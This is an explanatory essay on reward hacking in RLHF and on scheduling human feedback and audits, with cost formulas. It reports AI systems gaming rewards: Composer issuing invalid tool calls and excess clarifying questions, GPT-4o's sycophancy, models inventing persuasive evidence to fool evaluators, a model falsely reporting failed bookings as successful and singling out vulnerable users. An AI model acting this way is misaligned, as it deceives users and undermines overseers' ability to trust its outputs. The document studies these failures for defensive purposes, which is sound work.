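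People were fairly consistent at spotting these features once they knew what to look for. Five of the researchers independently rated how visible the feature was in 120 answers, and at least four gave the same rating for 84% of them. This is only weak evidence about whether they would have noticed an unfamiliar exploit.

Searching backwards through the logs is still useful after an alarm, because the developer has to decide which checkpoint to return to. Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend identifying a suspicious feature, measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, then reading closely around the point where it starts to become more common. In an exploratory test, an agent that compared little more than the first and last checkpoints correctly reported exploitation but dated its start to step 631, though it had begun around step 116.

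## Whether fresh feedback can itself be exploited

Pausing for new labels helps only if people judge the policy's current outputs better than the reward model does. Every schedule so far assumes they do. Two companies trained on the reactions of their own users, who respond far more often than paid labellers could, and their experience gives some idea of when this assumption fails.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

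Tab, an AI model in the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Tab therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones.

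The company later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, 2026). In each cycle, the software collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint and converts users' reactions into rewards. The developers then update the model, test it for regressions and release it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data are almost fully on-policy. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though the account gives no margins of error.

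If stale labels were the only cause of exploitation, this system should have been nearly immune. Composer found at least two exploits anyway.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command. The developers discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by an invalid call. More data would not have helped, because the software discarded the examples that showed the problem. The developers fixed it by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

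The second exploit was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Such questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward never turned against asking too many, and the editing rate would have collapsed if nobody had intervened. The team noticed through monitoring and changed the reward function. (The account doesn't explain how they found the broken tool calls.)

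Tab and Composer both received zero reward for doing nothing. For Tab, this was the point of the design. Composer's users had asked it to do something, so the same zero reward created a loophole. Collecting more user reactions would not have reduced the benefit of exploiting it.

The clarifying questions could also have raised one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard, and users keep 90% of edits on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. They then keep 80% of edits overall. If Composer responds to every hard task with a question instead of an edit, the share rises to 90%, although Composer is doing less work. There is no sign that the reported gain arose this way, but a team that tracked only this share could have mistaken the exploit for progress.

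### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, or eager to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

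A modest increase in the weight of the thumbs signal can make training reinforce flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 1 point lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still leads by 0.1. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

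Press accounts describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's own account, which says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarizing New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release.

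The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's immediate fix was to change the prompt and restore the earlier model, without retraining on new labels.

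#### What an earlier pause would have caught

Whether pausing for more feedback would have helped would have depended on whom OpenAI asked. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have favoured continuing, since the users in the A/B test liked the model. The expert testing before launch was in effect a pause, and it produced a correct but vague warning, which the company overrode.

The same testers might have had more influence halfway through training, when abandoning a checkpoint is easier than cancelling a finished update that test users like. But someone would have had to ask them specifically about sycophancy and decide beforehand that a bad answer would stop the run. The testers would also have needed to test the changes in combination. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and that it is adding sycophancy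 evaluations to its deployment process.

### An outdated reward model or a flawed judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The *proxy* reward is the one used in training. The *oracle* reward is what developers really want, such as a correct answer. The *human* reward is what people approve when they judge outputs in practice, often in a hurry.

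Labels on current outputs can correct a reward model that no longer matches the people it imitates. But if those people approve outputs that are not good, new labels from the same judgment process repeat the mistake. The two problems look identical in the training score.

| Problem | Proxy score | Approval in new labels | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated reward model | Rises | Falls | Falls |
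| Flawed judgment | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls |

Pausing for feedback can reveal that a reward model is outdated, because human judges will reject outputs that it scores highly. If the judges approve the outputs, the outputs may be good or the judges may be wrong, and collecting more feedback from the same judges won't settle which.

A larger batch can even make the problem worse. If people choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time, the majority of 25 labels has an 85% chance of favouring flattery, and the chance rises to about 98% with 101 labels.

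*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted people's reactions well. It was trained at Meta to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reactions.

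They then included this score in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 9.7% in a live test with a weight of 0.1, and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, and safety scores fell in both versions. Over-optimization also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Fresh reactions could not have fixed this, because users really were giving more Love reactions.

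#### Unlimited labels with the same bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume that the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences from infinite data and that the policy is the exact optimum under a KL penalty. Even then, if labellers tend to prefer answers that endorse a user's false belief, the policy can end up endorsing such beliefs more often than before training.

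Training can greatly amplify the labellers' bias. If they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.6, so a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterwards. With λ = 0.05, it would agree more than 99% of the time.

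Under mild optimization, the average strength of the preference, measured in log-odds, determines which answer the reward favours, rather than the number of pairs that go each way. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in each of nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth. The nine pairs add about 1.8 to the total log-odds and the tenth subtracts about 2.9, so the reward favours correction. A few firm rejections of flagrant falsehoods can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

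Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user suggested something false, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so optimizing for human preferences often makes answers more truthful. Their proposed remedy, like Cursor's, changes the reward. It subtracts a penalty when an answer endorses a false belief, but this requires a reliable detector, which the policy could also learn to exploit.

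One conjecture is that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt expresses. This is untested, but thumbs ratings in a chatbot come from the people who wrote the prompts.

#### Why routine checks miss it

Held-out labels offer little protection if they come from the same judges. A reward model's accuracy on them can also fall very little when training labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10% of the training labels at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of them reversed, the labels carried no information, and best-of-64 sampling was no better than choosing an answer at random. The reward model's scores for the selected answers still rose as more answers were sampled.

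Asking labellers for reasons can help a developer spot exploits in an audit, but it is also less dependable than it sounds. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a careful judgment, though this doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since someone with a real preference may not check the page carefully.

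### Outputs that mislead people

Wen and colleagues tested whether optimization can make wrong outputs more convincing to people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, with the option of running their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

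Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
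| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change.

#### A failed replication

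Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. On the reading task, the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which couldn't check the facts, could only reward arguments that sounded right. In their rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

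They then repeated training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the original pattern disappeared even without it.

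A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that such truncation is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The replication covers one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the problem fixed. The original results still show that arguments optimized against an uninformed judge can fool people who have three minutes with the passage, but they are poor evidence of how often a well-built RLHF run would produce such arguments.

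#### Fresh feedback from vulnerable users

The case against user ratings is stronger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on simulated users' ratings of its latest conversations. The ratings were always current, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error.

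In a therapy setting, the researchers had only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognize these vulnerable users and behave badly only with them. An audit could easily miss this. If 2% of conversations became worse and the rest stayed the same, the older checkpoint's win rate would rise from 50% to 51%, while the audit described earlier was designed to detect a win rate of 60%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the bad behavior too.

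Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulated users were cruder than real people, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in a product. Paid labellers are probably harder to exploit than users, since the policy usually has no information about the individual labeller and can't tailor an answer to that person's weaknesses.

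### Faster exposure and better-equipped judges

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that training on live user reactions creates more opportunities for exploitation, but argue that it also makes exploits harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it fails, which makes each attempted exploit a "bug report" for the developers.

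Fresh feedback can expose problems quickly, as when OpenAI learned within three days of starting its rollout what its earlier tests had missed. But someone has to look for problems the reward doesn't capture, as Cursor's team did by tracking how often Composer edited code. Frequent feedback is also more useful when people quickly discover whether an output was good. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and broken code is hard to ignore. But someone whose bad plan ChatGPT has praised may give a thumbs-up long before the plan fails.

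Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to close that gap in *RLHS* by changing what judges see. They trained a shopping assistant that knew each product's features, while the simulated customer had to rely on its advice. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gave a utility of 0.8.

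When the simulated customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while average utility fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When a language model simulated the purchase and showed customers how it turned out before they rated the assistant, satisfaction and utility both rose. Exaggeration no longer raised ratings, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had said. In a separate study with real participants, the assistant trained this way also produced higher utility and satisfaction.

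It can also help to give the judge the correct answers to a small share of the questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged solutions to reasoning problems, and the policy eventually learned to make it approve wrong ones, causing accuracy to collapse. Stopping training early avoided the collapse but left the judge exploitable. Giving the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the closest substitute is a small set of judgments from people with the time and information to check the work. These judgments are slower and cost more per label.

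## Weighing the cost of labels against the damage

Every pause requires new labels and staff time, and may leave processors idle. A developer has to weigh these costs against the damage that exploitation does between pauses. Public sources give rough prices for labels and computing, but almost none for the damage.

### What a pause costs

Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At $1 each, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $1.4 million.

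Simpler judgments are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers checked TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents per comment, and GPT-5.2 did the same work for about a tenth of a cent. The workers earned £9 (about $12) an hour, so each comment took about 25 seconds if wages made up the whole cost.

Much of the difference in price comes from how long each judgment takes. At $12 an hour, a four-second choice between two robot clips costs just over a cent. Three minutes checking an answer against a long passage costs 60 cents, and ten minutes testing a program costs $2. A specialist who charged $100 an hour would cost about $17 for the same ten-minute test.

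#### Experts and crowds

Suppose an expert picks the better answer 95% of the time and a crowd worker 70% of the time. If crowd workers make independent mistakes, a majority vote needs 15 of them to match the expert's accuracy on one question. But a reward model learns from many pairs, so the label on each pair doesn't have to be that reliable. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, the expert's label provides 0.71 bits of information and the crowd worker's 0.12, so an expert label is worth about six times the price.

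A developer can learn more from a mixed crowd by giving reliable people's feedback more weight. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each person's reliability during training. If someone is right with probability C, each verdict in favour of an action multiplies the odds that the action is best by C/(1 − C). This factor is 19 for the expert, 2.3 for the crowd worker and 1 for someone who guesses. A favourable verdict from someone who is usually wrong lowers the odds. The preliminary tests used simulated trainers, so they don't show how well this works when real workers make the same mistakes as each other.

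Cheap labels may not be worth the savings if many of them are wrong. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to press a button. An existing method succeeded in 16.0% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in 2.3% when 15% were wrong. Adding a rough hand-written reward to the learned one raised these success rates to 98.8% and 46.0%. A reasonable starting reward can therefore make up for a limited share of wrong labels.

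#### Waiting, retraining and lost work

Lambert puts the price of a small six-week labelling contract at about $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. If a buyer discards 30% of its $1 labels, each usable label costs $1.43.

Idle processors can cost more than the labels. At the rental price used earlier, 512 processors cost $1,024 an hour, so a 12-hour wait costs about $12,300. More labellers can shorten the wait. For example, 5,000 comparisons at three minutes each take 250 hours, which 21 people could finish in 12 hours.

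Developers publish very little about the other costs, including reward model retraining, staff time and the work they lose when they roll back a run. OpenAI described its GPT-4o rollback in detail but did not say what it cost. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

### A formula for the interval

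Suppose a pause costs F, exploitation begins with probability λ at each step, and each step from then until the next pause wastes h. (This λ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) If the developer pauses every τ steps, the pauses cost F/τ per step.

The chance that exploitation begins during an interval is about λτ. On average it begins halfway through and wastes τ/2 steps, so the expected damage is λhτ²/2 per interval, or λhτ/2 per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

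F/τ + λhτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

τ = √(2F/(λh))

Engineers use the same kind of square root to decide how often to save a long computation that might crash.

#### An example

For illustration, let F = $20,000, λ = 1/2,000 and h = $100. A pause could cost $20,000 if it needed 5,000 labels at $1 each, $12,300 for 12 hours of idle processors, and $2,700, which is a guess, for retraining and checks. The value of h is close to the cost of one training step of Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which took about 330 seconds and would cost $94 on 512 rented processors.

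With these values, the best interval is τ = √(2 × 20,000 × 2,000/100), or about 894 steps, and the total cost is about $45 per step. If the damage is ten times larger, the best interval falls to 283 steps, so the run should pause only about three times as often.

A slow labelling service has the opposite effect. If the processors sit idle for a week at each pause, F rises to about $180,000 and the best interval to 2,680 steps. If the run continues while people label, F falls to $7,700 and the best interval to 555 steps, but the labels are stale by the time they arrive.

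Rough figures are enough here, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. The best interval depends on the square root of λ, so an estimate of λ that is off by a factor of four puts the interval off by a factor of two. For tasks with known loopholes, a forecast of onset like SimHack's could supply that estimate.

The formula is an approximation. It gives a 45% chance of exploitation during an 894-step interval, but the exact figure is 36% because exploitation can begin only once before the next pause. An exact calculation gives a best interval of 1,064 steps, which lowers the cost by only about 1%.

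### When the assumptions fail

#### A changing risk

The formula assumes that exploitation is equally likely to begin at any step, but the risk may rise as the policy moves further from the answers that people have judged. If λ is 1/8,000 early in the run, 1/2,000 in the middle and 1/500 near the end, the best interval shrinks from about 1,790 steps to 890 and then 450. In the batched bandit schedule, by contrast, the intervals lengthen.

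Fresh labels may also lower the risk for a while, which the formula leaves out. If the risk falls to zero at each pause and then climbs steadily, the best interval is proportional to the cube root of F. Doubling the cost of a pause then lengthens the interval by 26% instead of 41%.

#### Missed exploits

If each pause has only a 50% chance of revealing the problem, exploitation lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval falls to 516 steps, and the cost rises from $45 to $77 per step.

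A cheap audit can work better than a full pause here. A developer could pay $300 for 300 comparisons between the current model's answers and an older checkpoint's while the run continues, and pause only if the older answers win too often. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, this audit has about an even chance of detecting a decline in which the older answer wins 55% of the time. A false alarm leads to a $20,000 pause, so the risk adds $1,000 to the average cost of an audit.

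Under these assumptions, the best gap between audits is about 130 steps. If verdicts take 12 hours, the audits, the pauses they trigger and the remaining damage cost about $36 per step in total. That is less than the $45 per step for scheduled full pauses that never miss anything.

This calculation gives every audit a new chance to catch the exploit, so it doesn't apply if the judges can't recognize it.

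#### Incomplete repair

The formula also assumes that the developer can go back to just before exploitation began. If the only saved checkpoint is from the last pause, the developer loses every step since then, including the good ones. This doubles the expected loss and shortens the best interval to 632 steps. Saving checkpoints more often is usually cheaper than pausing more often.

If training instead continues from the damaged policy, the damage may last beyond the next pause, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The formula then underestimates the damage from pausing late.

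#### Irreversible harm

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1 million. A company might easily survive losing $1 million but not $1 billion, so it shouldn't choose its schedule by average cost alone.

More pauses might not help enough either. With λ fixed at 1/2,000, exploitation has a 99% chance of beginning at least once in a run of 10,000 steps, however often the developer pauses. If the harm becomes irreversible after 50 steps of exploitation, the pauses have to be less than 50 steps apart, whatever the labels cost. If a single bad output can do irreversible harm, no interval is short enough, and the developer has to keep outputs from taking effect until someone has checked them.

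### Dividing a fixed number of labels over a run

Many developers have a fixed label budget and must decide when to use it. Early labels shape how the policy first changes, and a reward model may need a couple of thousand to be useful at all. Late labels cover the behaviour that optimization has produced, including any exploits.

As a simple model, suppose the reward model's error in each half of a run is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels from that half, and that errors in the second half do eight times as much damage. The best number of labels for each half is then proportional to the damage raised to the power 2/3, so the second half should get four times as many. With 20,000 labels, that means 4,000 early and 16,000 late. If early labels remain useful later, as they did when Wolf and colleagues pooled them, more of the budget should go to the first half.

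#### Schedules tested on robots

Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robots. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared three schedules with the same total number of labels:

- **Uniform:** the same number of labels in every session.
- **Decaying:** twice as many labels as the uniform schedule at first, then fewer, much as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017.
- **Increasing:** half as many labels as the uniform schedule at first, then more.

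Lee and colleagues tested the schedules with PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from preferences, and a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Over ten runs per schedule, neither alternative had a large advantage over the uniform schedule in most environments. They suggest trying schedules that adapt during training.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) found a small benefit from asking more often at the start. Its method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good" instead of comparisons, and combines a front-loaded schedule with a rule for choosing clips. In two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without either feature, though using both brought small, consistent gains. Competing methods performed similarly or worse when given the front-loaded schedule.

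The label budget in that study counted a rating and a comparison equally, although a comparison requires watching two clips. A developer who pays by the hour should compare schedules by labelling time instead of the number of labels.

The spacing of labeling sessions may matter as well as the total number of labels. Cao and colleagues normally collected 50 simulated labels every 5,000 steps, and also tried smaller batches and longer gaps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with 5 labels every 5,000 steps, and also with 50 labels every 20,000 steps. The second schedule provided two and a half times as many labels, which suggests that long gaps themselves reduce success. With a hand-written or AI-written reward as a starting point, success stayed at 85% or higher under all the reduced schedules.

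They also had five volunteers answer 400 questions about a robot learning to open a window, 20 every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with the starting reward than with PEBBLE alone. This shows that a few hundred human labels can be enough for a simple task, but both methods used the same schedule, so the trial doesn't show whether a different schedule would have worked better. The volunteers could also see each clip's total reward as a rough guide, which a labeller in a real project would not have.

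#### Training after the labels run out

Labels given at regular intervals can still run out early, leaving much of the run without any. In *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), simulated robots received 5 to 20 labels every 5,000 steps, up to a total of 250 or 1,000 depending on the task. At that rate, the labels would have run out between about step 125,000 and step 510,000 of a million-step run.

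Training still helped after that, raising the average success rate over six tasks by 4 to 11 percentage points for all seven methods between steps 500,000 and 1,000,000. Some methods got worse on individual tasks, including one that fell from 70% to 60% at opening a window. Early labels therefore often seem to be enough for simple movements. This is weaker evidence about language models, because they can produce a far wider range of unexpected behaviour late in a run.

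The choice of clips made a larger difference than any of these schedules. Ni and colleagues selected pairs in which the robot clearly moved, and moved in different directions, because people can compare these more easily. On a door-locking task, their best method nearly always succeeded with 250 labels, while the others needed 1,000 or more.

#### Keeping some labels in reserve

Since no fixed schedule has a clear advantage, a developer could spread part of the label budget evenly over the run and keep the rest for when warning signs appear. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest adjusting the waiting period after each request until the average rate of requests matches the budget. Without a waiting period, requests after an early alarm could use up the whole reserve.

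A run may also need a different kind of label near its end. *QUIVER* (2026), which studies how to choose between types of preference question, divides the expected value of each answer by its price. It suggests that more expensive, more informative questions may be worthwhile late in fine-tuning, when the model has to distinguish between good answers. This is only a proposal for RLHF, because the experiments were on a different kind of optimization. It fits the argument for using crowd workers early, when many errors are obvious, and saving experts for later.

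### AI labels as a substitute

AI judges are cheap and fast enough to label answers continuously. In online AI feedback, the software samples two answers from the current policy at each training step, and a language model picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes this approach to the prohibitive cost of human labels. The policy learns directly from the AI's choices, so no separate reward model needs retraining.

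The table shows how this changes the earlier example, with 5,000 labelled pairs per pause and the same values of λ and h. The second row assumes that people label the 250 hardest pairs at $10 each and return them in two hours.

| Who labels | Labels | Idle processors | Retraining and checks | Total (F) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $5,000 | $12,300 | $2,700 | $20,000 | 894 steps |
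| AI, with people for hard pairs | $2,550 | $2,050 | $2,700 | $7,300 | 540 steps |
| AI only | $50 | $0 | $2,700 | $2,750 | 332 steps |
| AI only, no reward model | $50 | $0 | $0 | $50 | 45 steps |

In the second row, most of the saving comes from the shorter wait. If the 250 human labels took 12 hours to arrive, a pause would still cost about $17,550. Sending only a few pairs to people is therefore most useful when those people are available at short notice.

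The way a developer asks the AI for labels also affects their quality. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that, across a wide range of AI judges, numerical scores agreed with human preferences more often than choices between two answers did.

#### Sending the hard cases to people

*RLTHF* (2025) describes one way to find the pairs that need human correction. A language model first labels every pair from general instructions, and the developers train a reward model on these labels. They use the reward model's scores to identify labels that are probably wrong, have people correct them, and repeat the process. They aim to match the quality of full human labelling with a small fraction of the human work.

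*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to a bandit problem, where the learner is penalized for each question and asks only when its two best options seem close in value. Like the earlier rules based on uncertainty, this rule misses cases where the learner is confident but wrong.

The method in *RLTHF* is better at catching random mistakes than consistent ones. If an AI judge occasionally picks the wrong answer, a reward model trained on all its labels will tend to score the other answer higher, and people will review those labels. But if the judge always picks longer answers, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher too, and those labels will look correct.

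Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human labels are low in bias only by comparison, given the human biases already described. AI judges have biases of their own, including a preference for answers they wrote themselves, which is a particular risk when the judge and the policy come from the same family of models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also warns that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

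The 45-step interval in the table is therefore misleading if the policy is exploiting the judge, because the judge will approve the exploit at every pause. Some of the money saved by using AI labels should go to human checks of randomly chosen outputs. For $300, a developer can buy 300 human labels or at least 30,000 AI labels. If the AI judge favours its own style of writing, that bias will probably affect all the AI labels, but the 300 human labels could reveal it.
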